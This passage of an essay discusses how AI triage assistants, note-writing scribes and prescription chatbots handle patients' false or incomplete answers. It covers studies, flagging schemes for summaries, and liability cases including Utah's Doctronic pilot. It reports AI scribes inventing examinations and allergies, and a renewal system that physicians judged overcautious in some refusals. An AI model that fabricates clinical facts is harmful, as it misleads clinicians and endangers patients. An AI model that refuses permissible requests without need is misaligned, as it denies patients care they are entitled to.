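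Many of Afrasyab's deletions cut a message off in the middle of a word, which makes it obvious that something is missing, whereas a false denial gives no such sign. All these tests involved missing information rather than lies, so they probably overestimate how often a model would question an answer that seems complete.

### When people overstate their need

The formula for denials assumes that nobody falsely admits to anything. That assumption is reasonable for sildenafil, which few men would pretend to have taken. It fails when people can gain from a false claim, as when patients exaggerate to be seen sooner.

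Suppose 100 people ask a clinic for help. Twenty have urgent problems and say so, and 30 others exaggerate theirs enough to sound urgent. The clinic marks all 50 as urgent, though only 40% are. If it has 20 appointments that day and fills them at random from those 50, it will see an average of 8 urgent patients, instead of the 20 it would have seen if nobody had exaggerated.

The claims are still useful, because choosing at random from all 100 people would reach only about 4 urgent patients. But the clinic can't find the urgent patients it missed by discounting what people say. Discounting every claim by the same amount leaves the order of the queue unchanged, while discounting some claims more than others requires a way to tell who is exaggerating, and the wording alone is a poor guide to that.

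Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing to send it and the receiver can't verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such a message can convey when the sender and receiver want somewhat different things. For instance, a patient might want slightly more urgent care than the clinic would choose if it knew everything.

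Exact honesty cannot last in this situation. If the clinic believed every number, each patient would add a little to his. The clinic would learn to subtract, and patients would add more. Crawford and Sobel showed that the messages settle into broad categories, so the clinic learns roughly how ill someone is but not exactly. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more the clinic can learn from the messages.

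*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives a numerical example that adapts easily to a clinic. Suppose severity is evenly spread from 0 to 100, and each patient wants the clinic to treat him as 12 points worse than he is. Patients' reports can then distinguish at most two categories of severity, 0 to 26 and 26 to 100. The clinic treats each patient as having the average severity for his category, either 13 or 63.

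A patient at 26 wants the clinic to treat him as a 38. He would be treated as a 13 in the lower category and a 63 in the upper one, each 25 points off, so he has no reason to prefer either. Anyone less ill does better in the lower category, and anyone more ill does better in the upper one. The two categories are therefore stable, but the clinic can no longer distinguish a patient at 30 from one at 95. If patients wanted only 1 extra point instead of 12, seven categories could be stable.

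In this model, patients don't want unlimited care. Someone with a mild cold, for example, would rather not spend a night in hospital. If all patients wanted to be seen first, however mild their problem, they would all make the same claim and the clinic would learn nothing from it. At the extremes, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, complete honesty is possible when the two sides want the same thing, and talk is useless when one side's gain is always the other's loss.

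Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people revealed less as interests diverged, but often still more than the theory predicts. Many patients would presumably feel bad about taking someone else's place. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places such cases between cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, and situations where people can withhold facts but not lie about them.

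### Checks, costs and more capacity

Random checks change the situation because they make it possible to verify a claim. Suppose a nurse at the clinic calls half of the 50 people marked urgent and always judges correctly. On average she finds 15 of the 30 who exaggerated. That leaves 35 people marked urgent, 57% of whom really are, and the 20 appointments now reach about 11 urgent patients instead of 8. Calling people at random also avoids singling out those who write badly or seem suspicious.

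Checks may also discourage exaggeration, but only if getting caught carries a penalty. If the clinic checks one claim in ten, a purely self-interested person gains from exaggerating unless the penalty is more than nine times the advantage. The penalty can be smaller if the clinic checks more often.

A clinic could also make every urgent claim harder to submit by charging a fee or requiring a long form or a trip to the building. This helps if people with mild problems are less willing to meet the requirement. But a fee may be a greater burden for a poor woman with pneumonia than for a rich man with a cold, and a long form is hardest for someone who is very ill.

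Adding appointments is expensive, but it reduces the harm even if people keep exaggerating. With 50 appointments, the clinic could see everyone it had marked urgent, including all 20 who needed urgent care. People would also have less reason to exaggerate if an ordinary request got them seen within a day or two.

The main objection to penalties is that they may deter honest people in need. A woman with chest pain often can't know whether it is her heart or indigestion. If a clinic punishes false alarms, she may decide to wait. A tenant whose landlord threatened her in person has no eviction letter, and she may not apply for help if she thinks a charity will accuse her of lying.

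The clinic might not see this harm in its own figures. Suppose a penalty stops 24 of the 30 exaggerators from claiming to be urgent, but also stops 4 of the 20 urgent patients. The clinic then marks 22 people as urgent, and the share of them who really are urgent rises from 40% to 73%. That percentage leaves out the 4 urgent patients who were deterred.

Whether the penalty is worthwhile depends partly on how many appointments the clinic has. With 20 appointments, the clinic would see about 15 urgent patients with the penalty and 8 without it, so by that count the penalty does more good than harm. With 50 appointments, it would see all 20 urgent patients without the penalty, so adding it would only put some of them at risk.

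A fair penalty also requires the clinic to establish that someone lied rather than misjudged a symptom, which is often impossible. Staff can instead move a patient down the queue when a check shows that the problem can wait. This removes most of the reward for exaggerating, and a frightened patient who was wrong about her chest pain loses only a place she didn't need.

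## Marking doubt in summaries and replies

A nurse may treat the man with chest pain after reading only a summary of what he told the triage assistant. If the summary accurately repeats his false answer, it is wrong about him, and comparing it with the transcript will not reveal the error.

Suppose he got his sildenafil on prescription this time, and the assistant can see the pharmacy's dispensing record. The assistant could write up his answer in three ways.

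| Line in the summary | What the nurse would probably do |
|---|---|
| "Takes no medicines except a blood-pressure tablet." | Treat the matter as settled and give nitroglycerin |
| "Reports taking no medicines except a blood-pressure tablet." | Ask again if she has time, or skim past "reports", a word she sees in many notes |
| "Reports taking no medicines except a blood-pressure tablet. Pharmacy dispensed sildenafil on 28 November." | Ask when he last took one, and hold back the nitrate until she knows |

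A model that reads the summary next, for instance to suggest a drug for the pain, is in a worse position than the nurse because it can't walk over and ask him.

The word "dispensed" matters too, because the record doesn't show that he took any. "Takes sildenafil" would replace one unsupported statement with another.

### What note-writing tools keep

Many clinicians now use AI scribes, programs that turn a consultation into a draft note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one error in 31.3% of the 565 notes. That figure depends heavily on the standard for counting an error. The AI models that checked the errors had instructions to reject any they could reasonably dispute. In a sample of the notes, a lenient instruction raised the share with an error from 27.8% to 96.5%.

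The kinds of error are more informative than the rate. During one telephone consultation, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, but the scribe's note included a physical examination describing the rash. The same scribe also listed a temperature the patient had taken at home among the clinic's own measurements, and recorded it wrongly as 13.7°C. If a scribe recorded a false answer this way, the next reader would think a clinician had observed it.

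Scribes also filled gaps. In a chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible in the recording, but the note listed an aspirin allergy, which could lead staff to withhold a drug he needed. Another note recorded that a patient denied swelling and redness, although the patient had reported inflamed knees and the examination had found both. A later reader might conclude that the patient had lied. Linking each line of the note to the matching moment in the recording would let readers check it.

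Fox and colleagues gave none of the products a patient record, so they could not test whether a scribe would point out a conflict like the one over sildenafil.

Scribes' drafts may also sound too certain. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared 62,811 sections of AI drafts with the versions clinicians signed. Where clinicians reworded a sentence, they added hedges to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all the hedges from 3,135. The most common swap was "likely" to "possibly". The comparison does not show whether clinicians were restoring hedges the scribe had dropped from the conversation or adding new ones. The study also counted ordinary words such as "or" and "if" as hedges.

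Models seem to preserve a hedge once it is in the record. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, inserted an unsupported diagnosis into real hospital records as a possibility, then had models summarise each record with and without it. The inserted diagnosis carried over into 24.6% of the main model's summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and 16.1% when it was not. The models almost always described it as possible, and standard quality scores did not detect the problem.

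A clinician reviewed 24 of these cases and judged that the record did not support the diagnosis in 14. The unsupported diagnosis appeared in the summary in seven of the 14, and the clinician thought five of those seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. A bare "possibly" therefore does little to stop a weak claim from spreading, because it gives the next reader neither the claim's source nor a way to settle it.

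### Source, conflict and consequence

A more useful warning can include up to three flags. A source flag shows who supplied a fact ("patient's own account"). A conflict flag gives the evidence against that fact ("pharmacy dispensed sildenafil on 28 November"). A consequence flag shows what would change if the fact were false ("nitroglycerin may be dangerous if he took sildenafil in the past 24 hours").

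Every line in a summary needs a source, but few will have a conflict to mark, and only statements that could change a decision need a consequence flag. If the assistant marked everything, the nurse would soon stop reading the marks.

The assistant also doesn't need to be suspicious to add a consequence flag. It can attach one to the medicine list of every man with chest pain, including those whose pharmacy records show no conflict.

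Each of the three flags describes a statement, but a credibility score, such as "reliability: 40%", describes a person. The man lied about his tablets but is telling the truth about his pain, and a low score could make the nurse doubt both. Staff might also still see the score at his next visit, when he may have nothing to hide. Like the NarxCare scores described earlier, it would give him nothing specific to answer.

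### Corrections that people miss

When replying to the man directly, the assistant can raise the conflict, but only if the assistant notices it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how seven models correct mistakes, using false statements from academic exam questions in five languages. In the main test, the prompt mentioned the false statement while asking for something else, such as search terms for a student's revision.

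The models objected in 65.3% of these replies. They mixed an objection with praise or agreement in 29.4% of all the replies, usually putting the agreement first. The replies averaged 47 lines, and the objection took up two or three of those lines.

The researchers then showed different kinds of replies to 300 speakers of English, German or Chinese, who rated the accuracy of each false statement before and after reading a reply. Among English and German speakers, only replies that explicitly called the statement wrong reliably lowered the ratings. Even after those replies, only 46.7% of English speakers' final ratings and 43.8% of German speakers' marked the statement as inaccurate. After an indirect objection, about 29% did in both groups.

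Chinese speakers responded differently. Only replies that agreed first and then objected indirectly made a significant difference to their ratings. The Chinese speakers were also more educated than the other participants, so language may not be the reason for the difference. A hospital should test its wording on its own patients.

These participants were reading about technical subjects, and a man might more easily notice a remark about his own tablets. But he may also be frightened and in pain, and read less carefully than a paid study participant.

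The assistant has no grounds to tell him his answer is false, because the pharmacy record doesn't prove that he took the drug. But it can state the conflict openly: "Your pharmacy gave you sildenafil on 28 November. When did you last take it? It can be dangerous with a heart drug we may give you." For most patients, this should probably come first, before any thanks for a clear history.

### How people react to an accusation

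Text-based lie detectors are wrong too often to justify having a system tell the nurse that the man is probably lying, and people use even accurate detectors poorly.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether accounts of events such as car accidents and operations were true. Each account came with a verdict and confidence level from a fictitious AI lie detector. The detector was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% of the time for the rest.

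The participants and the AI answered on the same scale, which after conversion ran from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true). The participants' answers were on average 19.4 points closer to "true" than the AI's when it labelled an account a lie, and 5.3 points closer to "lie" when it labelled one true. The more confident the accusation, the further people moved away from it. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overrate their own ability to spot lies and are reluctant to accuse someone without a good reason.

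Part of this pattern may be arithmetic. Someone who ignored the AI and answered 60 every time would be 55 points from a confident accusation at 5 but only 15 points from a hesitant one at 45, so she would appear to reject confident accusations more strongly.

Participants with the better detector judged more accurately, so they did not ignore the AI completely, but they still did worse than the detector alone. One measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen lie. The better detector scored 0.90 on this measure, and the people using it scored 0.76. People using the weaker detector were not significantly more accurate than that detector alone.

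Some people may trust a lie detector's verdict too much. In an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, cited by Loconte and colleagues, people who chose to see the verdict were more likely to follow its accusations than people who saw it automatically. If a summary called a patient a probable liar, some nurses might dismiss the warning and others might act on it without checking. Making the warning sound more certain would not help either group. If the summary instead cited a dated entry in a dispensing record, both groups would have something to ask about.

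### What doubt costs honest patients

Clinicians also sometimes show in their notes that they disbelieve a patient. Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, searched 13 million notes from an American health system for words such as "claims", "insists" and "adamant", and for "poor historian", which means a patient who gives an unreliable account. Fewer than 1% of the notes contained such language.

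After the researchers adjusted for differences such as age, insurance and some diagnoses, the odds of finding language that cast doubt on the patient were 29% higher in notes about Black patients than in notes about white patients. The odds of finding praise such as "good historian" were 18% lower. Notes about Asian patients had lower odds of doubting language and higher odds of praise than notes about white patients. The notes can't show which patients were telling the truth, but Beach and colleagues argue that differences across so many patients suggest racial bias.

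Lee, Aysola and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, used a much broader definition of doubt language and found it in 71.0% of 54,936 hospital admission notes, again more often for Black patients. "Denies" and "reports" each appeared in about 42% of the notes, and "claims" in only 0.3%. Lee and colleagues suggest "She took all her medications" as a more neutral version of "She reports taking all her medications".

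That change would remove the source, which is kinder to an honest patient but also puts an unattributed "takes no medicines except a blood-pressure tablet" in the man's summary. Lee and colleagues accept that researchers still need to find out whether words like "claims" and "reports" make later clinicians doubt the patient. "Claims" very probably does, but "reports" may not.

Clinicians who edit AI drafts face the same problem. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, searched 66,297 draft sections for words from a list of stigmatising terms. They found at least one in 21.4% of the drafts and in 24.0% of the edited versions. The words that clinicians added most often were "states" and "apparently". "Apparently" sounds sceptical, but a clinician who adds "states" may simply be restoring a source that the scribe left out. (The most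 frequent match in the drafts was "control", which can be as innocent as "blood-pressure control", so the percentages probably overstate the stigma.)

Sceptical wording can affect treatment. *Words Matter*, a training workshop for health staff, describes a 2018 experiment by Goddu and colleagues in which medical students and junior doctors read about a patient with sickle cell disease, which causes attacks of severe pain. Those given a biased description viewed the patient more negatively and were less likely to recommend opioid painkillers.

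Language models react similarly. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, and asked them to choose a treatment. The researchers reworded the notes to express doubt, blame or contempt without changing the medical facts. For example, "still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'".

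The models tended to recommend less care after reading the reworded notes, and even one reworded sentence had an effect. Doubt lowered the treatment scores more than blame or contempt did. Higher scores meant more care, which is not always better, but the rewording gave the models no medical reason to recommend less.

The wording had a much larger effect than the patient's race, age or gender, but it could still lead to unequal treatment of racial groups. If clinicians write "insists" more often about Black patients, even a model that ignores race completely could recommend less care for them.

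For each illness, Huang and colleagues had the most affected model rewrite the note in neutral language before choosing a treatment. This helped less than letting the model reason for longer, and neither method removed the effect. It would be safer to write the note in neutral language from the start.

A summary could show the source without sounding sceptical by putting everything a patient says under a heading such as "From the patient" and writing it plainly, as in "Takes one blood-pressure tablet." Because the heading would be the same for everyone, it could not single out the patients a clinician distrusts. A hospital could test whether nurses still notice the source when it is in a heading rather than in the sentence.

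Clinicians' opinions need attribution too. *Implying implausibility and undermining versus accepting peoples’ experiences of suicidal ideation*, a study of assessments in emergency departments, mentions a case in which staff recharacterised a patient's suicide attempt as "impulsive", although she disagreed. Later staff who read only that word might underestimate her risk. A summary with the wording "Assessor's view: impulsive. Patient disagrees" would at least show them that the description was disputed, so they could ask about it.

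### When silence does harm

A hospital worried about stigma could tell its assistant never to express doubt. The man with chest pain might then get nitroglycerin even though the assistant had the dispensing record. Beach and colleagues consider this objection and agree that failing to question a false history can be dangerous. They do not want to stop clinicians from recording such doubts.

The choice is easier when there is a record to cite. If the summary includes "Pharmacy dispensed sildenafil on 28 November," the nurse knows what to ask the patient. From "Patient claims he takes nothing else," she learns only that someone doubts him. The pharmacy line is more useful and less insulting, so respect and safety don't conflict in this case.

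Marking doubt can conflict with treating a patient fairly when a clinician has only an impression. If a patient's account is incomplete, Beach and colleagues suggest describing the problem, as in "patient is uncertain of some details", instead of calling the patient a poor historian. A clinician who believes that a patient is malingering may have to write that down, preferably with reasons. An assistant with only typed answers rarely has good reasons to believe this. It can still add a consequence flag, and an honest user would then have only one more question to answer.

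Even factual flags for conflicts between patients' answers and their records could burden some groups more than others. People who see many doctors have longer records, with more old or mistaken entries that their answers might contradict. A hospital should therefore track whom the assistant flags and how often the record turns out to be wrong. When the patient was right, staff should correct the record, or the same flag will appear at his next visit.

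## Who is responsible when the error began with the user

If the man with chest pain denies taking sildenafil and nitroglycerin then injures him, he may sue the hospital, and its lawyers will point to his denial. American courts were deciding similar cases decades before hospitals had triage assistants.

### What patients owe their doctors

*Can Patients Contribute to Medical Negligence?* (Panique, 2003) describes the Kentucky case Mackey v. Greenview Hospital. The day before a breast biopsy, a patient whom Panique calls Mrs Clark filled in a hospital form with a nurse's help and listed Lasix, a strong diuretic that doctors also use to treat heart disease. Nobody put the form in her chart. The next day, two doctors each asked whether she took any medicines, and she said no. She also told one of them that she had no heart disease. During the biopsy her heart stopped, and she suffered permanent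 brain damage.

Her family sued the doctors, who replied that she had been contributorily negligent. They produced evidence that she knew about her heart condition, including an attack of severe chest pain two weeks earlier and the nitroglycerin she was taking. If they had known, they could have postponed the biopsy until her potassium reached a suitable level. The jury sided with the doctors, and the appeal court upheld the verdict. The doctors had no binding duty to look at the nurse's form, but if they had seen it and ignored the Lasix, they could not have blamed her for not telling them.

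At that time, Kentucky barred a careless plaintiff from recovering anything. Its supreme court changed this in 1984, and juries now divide the damages by each side's share of the fault. A jury today could find Mrs Clark partly responsible and still award her family some damages.

The lie must also have affected the decision. A paramedic who would have given the nitrate anyway, as some in the survey described earlier apparently would, can hardly blame the patient's denial.

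In *Brown v. Dibbell* (1999), an opinion by Chief Justice Abrahamson, the Wisconsin Supreme Court set out the patient's duty in more detail. A woman had both breasts removed because she feared cancer, although her surgeon had told her there was no sign of it. She had complications and sued, claiming that he had not properly explained the alternatives. The jury found him negligent in obtaining her consent but put half the blame on her, which would have halved her $150,000 in damages. The defence argued that she might have falsely told her doctors that her mother had had breast cancer, which would have made her own risk look higher.

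The court ordered a new trial, partly because the trial judge's instructions about the patient's negligence had been too general. Abrahamson wrote that when a doctor asks about something relevant to the decision, a patient must answer truthfully and completely "to the extent possible". But patients normally have no duty to question what the doctor tells them or to do their own research, because the doctor has the medical knowledge.

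That ruling concerned consent to surgery, and it binds only Wisconsin's courts. Still, both cases support the principle that patients must take ordinary care in answering, and that clinicians have the main duty to draw out the history.

Under that principle, a man who denies taking sildenafil when asked directly has failed in his part, but one who did not know his supplement contained it has not. A man who forgot probably has not failed either. If nobody asks about medicines, the hospital has failed.

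The wording of the question matters too. Someone who takes Viagra twice a month may not think of it when a program asks what medicines he is on, and a jury could reasonably blame the question.

### The unread form

Mrs Clark's doctors escaped blame partly because the nurse's form never reached them. A triage assistant with access to the hospital's records could compare her "no" with that form in seconds, so a court might expect more of a hospital that had such an assistant.

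Courts have raised their expectations in this way before. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, an American appeal court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could apply the same reasoning to a hospital that never switched on its software's check of medicine lists.

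It is less clear whose knowledge counts. Suppose the assistant reads the form and mentions the Lasix near the bottom of a long summary that the doctor only skims. The Mackey court did not have to decide whether a doctor has "seen" something that only his software has read. If that counts as seeing it, hospitals have a reason to limit what the assistant reads, so that staff can truthfully say they did not know. A better test would be what a careful hospital would have checked, because a hospital would then gain nothing by restricting what its software reads.

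### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has already had to decide how much of the file a system should read. Since January 2026, Doctronic has run a chatbot there that renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. State law normally reserves renewals for licensed professionals, but the state waived that rule for a year in an agreement signed in October 2025, which it published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

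A patient first proves who he is and uploads a photograph of his pill bottle or an old label. The system then checks Surescripts, a national prescription database, for anything more recent. It asks him whether the drug is working, what side effects and allergies he has, what other drugs and supplements he takes, and what has changed in his health. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

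The first three steps are hard to fake, but they mostly establish that the patient has a prescription. Checking whether the drug is still safe for him depends largely on his own answers. The list of drugs attached to the agreement includes nitroglycerin, which is dangerous to take with sildenafil, and the database would not show sildenafil that a patient had got from a friend.

In May 2026, Utah considered whether to require more than the dispensing record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared that record with a full health record, which may also contain laboratory results, blood-pressure readings and diagnoses that patients do not volunteer. The memorandum's examples include a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone who takes an antidepressant and a recent pregnancy in someone whose medicine could harm the fetus. A health record may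 also show that a doctor stopped a drug that still looks active in the dispensing data.

The Office set out three options.

| Option | Rule | The Office's view |
|---|---|---|
| A. Hard requirement | Renew only if Doctronic can retrieve the patient's health record, or if he accepts a free telehealth appointment | Closest to what critics want, but would shut out many people |
| B. Soft encouragement | Recommend the record or the appointment, let him decline, and record his reason | Keeps access open and shows what gets in patients' way |
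| C. No change | Carry on with the dispensing record and his answers | Adds no obstacles, but leaves the gap in information |

It chose B because a hard requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot was meant to help. It cited an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Another reason was that ordinary practice is often no better informed, since covering doctors approve refills from a queue and pharmacists in most states can issue emergency refills from the dispensing history alone.

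The Office admitted that this comparison has limits. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. The pilot also deals mostly with chronic illness, where a long record is most useful.

The memorandum says little about patients who mislead. Under option B, anyone with something to hide can cite privacy and decline to share his record. Most people who do this will have nothing dangerous to conceal, so treating a refusal as suspicious would be unfair. But the check is weakest for patients who are hiding something dangerous, and they need it most. A telehealth appointment would not reliably fix this, since a patient can lie to a doctor by video too.

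The Office relied more on restricting which drugs could be refilled. The list already excluded controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The Office now wanted flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and the rest of its class removed. Three drugs that prevent blood clots (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel) could stay, but each refill would begin with questions about bleeding, recent painkiller use and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the request to a doctor. Patients on these drugs would also need current laboratory results on file and regular visits to a doctor.

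Removing a drug protects patients whether or not they are honest. The bleeding questions work only if the patient answers truthfully, and someone who wants his tablets today has a reason to deny any bleeding. The laboratory results are therefore probably the more dependable safeguard.

### Who pays if a renewal goes wrong

Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its services did not create a doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office objected that the company was in effect exercising a doctor's judgement. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and no longer applying the other two provisions to prescription renewals.

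The original agreement already preserved the right of injured people to sue. But the state agreed not to discipline the company for practising without a licence, or a doctor who is merely the named prescriber and never deals with the patient. If that doctor faces no discipline and the company's terms excuse it, an injured patient could struggle to hold anyone responsible for the decision.

The malpractice clause also matters when a patient gives false answers. In Mackey, the doctors could blame Mrs Clark only because they owed her a duty, which the jury weighed against her own. A company that denies any such duty wants careful answers from the patient without promising the same care in its questions.

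Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). In the same report, Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says that courts have not settled whether the company behind an AI prescriber is responsible in the way a doctor would be, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them.

### What has happened in Utah since

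That spring, before the memorandum appeared, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had sent a letter urging the state to suspend the programme immediately. Its members had learned of the pilot from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. The two sides later set up a joint working group.

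In the pilot's first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When a reviewer asked for more information, a second physician looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved the renewal.

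These figures provide almost no evidence about false answers. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient lied to the chatbot, the physician read the same lie. Checking for such lies would require comparing a sample of patients' answers with their full health records or blood tests. The state has started an independent review, which could include such a comparison.

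The physicians also thought the system was too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew, and a Doctronic founder said the company could adjust it to approve more. That may be sensible, but a refusal that looks overcautious when every answer is true may protect a patient who has left something out.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's own status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. It said outside testers had found possible weaknesses under "adversarial usage", but that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. A patient who hides a medication out of embarrassment falls somewhere between adversarial and typical users, because he is withholding information the system needs but isn't attacking it.

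*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October, Utah was running similar pilots with three other companies. One of the companies, Legion, must pass a patient to a clinician at once if its system detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The system can only detect what the patient reveals, and many people hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians.

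On 24 November, Utah published a draft law for its 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes three classes of clinical AI: systems that only assist, systems that act first under an approved protocol, and systems that diagnose or prescribe without meaningful review. A review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. Under the draft, the company would be liable as a healthcare provider, with no protection from malpractice claims. If the draft passes in that form, it will resolve, for Utah, much of what Mello described as open.

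### Misuse as a defence in Raine v. OpenAI

A developer has already blamed a user's conduct in court. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. In its November answer, the company denied that ChatGPT caused his death and argued that any harm resulted at least partly from misuse. It cited breaches of its terms of use and Raine's statements that some of his requests were for fiction. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI was blaming everyone but itself, including a boy who had used ChatGPT in the way it was designed to work.

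Under California law, a user's misuse defeats a product claim completely only if it was so unforeseeable that the company could not fairly be held responsible. Otherwise, a jury can treat the misuse as one of several causes and reduce the damages. Juries also judge a teenager's care by what is reasonable for someone of the same age and experience, which makes it harder to put most of the blame on a 16-year-old.

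The terms of use can help either side. They show that OpenAI told users not to do certain things, but they also suggest that it expected some users to do them anyway. Courts should be careful with the second inference, because otherwise companies would be better off not warning anyone. Since a rule that few people read is a weak precaution, it is more useful to ask what else a company did about a danger it had foreseen.

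*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight more suits from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in a single week of October 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports another case that month, in which parents claim that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it advised their daughter on reducing her medication.

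If a court accepted that argument, the principle from Mackey and Brown might apply to chatbots. The company would then have the main duty to ask about the patient's history, but it could defend itself by showing that she had answered falsely. Nothing in the published summary of this case suggests that she did.

### What developers tell their models

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its model Claude should behave, acknowledges that Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to. It suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message and choosing the response that would be best across the whole group. A claim to be a doctor can justify a fuller answer about medicines, but Claude should remember that people sometimes pretend to be doctors.

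An earlier version, which became public in late 2025, said that someone who gives false context to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for the resulting harm. It also said that Claude acts reasonably if it does its best with a sensible reading of what it has been told.

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, made a similar point in 2024. In one example, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. OpenAI wanted the model to answer, and accepted that the model might sometimes help a thief, since it cannot tell thieves from shopkeepers.

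This is reasonable guidance for a model. A model that demanded proof of everything would be useless, and a person who lies to get dangerous information deserves blame for what he does with it. But these passages mainly concern people who lie to get something the model would otherwise withhold. The man with chest pain isn't lying to get anything out of the triage assistant. He is the one his lie will hurt, and telling the model that responsibility has shifted to him does nothing to protect him.

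A company cannot settle its legal responsibility by writing rules for its own product. Imagining everyone who might send a message is more useful here, because it also covers users who conceal something. Among men with chest pain who type "just a blood-pressure tablet", a few will have taken sildenafil, so the best response to the whole group includes a specific question about that drug.

### The new European rules

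The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

An injured user has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A court considers how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, including some kinds of misuse. Patients often conceal things, so a triage assistant that never asks about Viagra before recommending a nitrate might count as defective, even if the patient would have lied about taking it.

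The user's own fault becomes relevant only then. If both the defect and the injured person's fault caused the damage, the court may reduce or remove the manufacturer's liability. The directive's example is someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the harm. The directive gives no formula, so national courts will have to decide how a lie compares with a skipped update, and they may well disagree.

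Another uncertainty, which could matter more, is whether the directive covers a chatbot's advice. The directive does not count information, such as the contents of an e-book, as a product, and a manufacturer may argue that the advice is information in the same sense. A patient could reply that the software produced the advice by processing what the patient typed, so a flaw in how it does this is a flaw in the software. That seems the better reading for a triage assistant that ranks patients, but it seems less certain for a general chatbot.

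Unless the hospital substantially modifies the software, claims against it will usually fall under national negligence law instead, where it can argue that it took reasonable care.

### Lies from fear and lies for gain

Under these laws, the main question is whether the user was at fault, and juries and judges decide how much the user's reasons matter. People give false answers for different reasons. The man with chest pain hides his sildenafil use out of embarrassment, a mother hides her partner's violence because she fears losing her children, and a third person invents a back injury to get an insurance payment.

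The mother has the best excuse, since by telling the truth she could lose something no one should have to risk for medical care. The man's excuse is weaker, because honesty would have caused him only a moment's discomfort. But he probably had no idea that the tablet mattered, and it is hard to blame him for a risk he didn't know he was taking. If the assistant had told him that one of the hospital's drugs could be fatal with Viagra and he had still denied taking it, he would bear much more of the blame. The person who invents an injury has little reason to complain about a wrong conclusion, because he intends the system to reach one.

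Fear is a weaker excuse for hiding the truth when doing so endangers other people. A pilot who hides his seizures from a medical examiner may be terrified of losing his job, but his passengers have not agreed to share the risk.

A user who lies to a language model is no less to blame because its designer could have foreseen the lie. Similarly, a burglar is no less guilty because the caretaker left the door unlocked, though the caretaker was still careless. Blaming the designer more doesn't require blaming the user less. But a court dividing a fixed sum in damages has to weigh one person's fault against another's. People who argue about responsibility for AI errors often shift from asking who is to blame to asking how to divide the damages.

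Designers can foresee lies told for gain as easily as lies told from shame, but lies told from shame are easier to prevent. A better question may get the truth from an embarrassed user, while a user who wants money will adapt the lie to whatever the system asks. The designer should therefore usually bear more of the responsibility when shame or fear caused the lie, because a modest change could have prevented the harm.

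Incentives support the same conclusion. Hardly any patient knows the law on contributory negligence, so reducing the man's damages won't make the next embarrassed patient more honest. Making the hospital pay might lead it to add the question. But a person planning an insurance fraud may well think about what he could lose.

The duty to guard against foreseeable lies need only cover precautions that are a small burden compared with the harm they prevent. That includes asking every man with chest pain about Viagra, but not running a lie detector on his answers. This limit addresses the objection that hospitals and developers, if liable for foreseeable lies, would interrogate everyone, a real burden that would fall mostly on honest patients.

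### Dividing the responsibility

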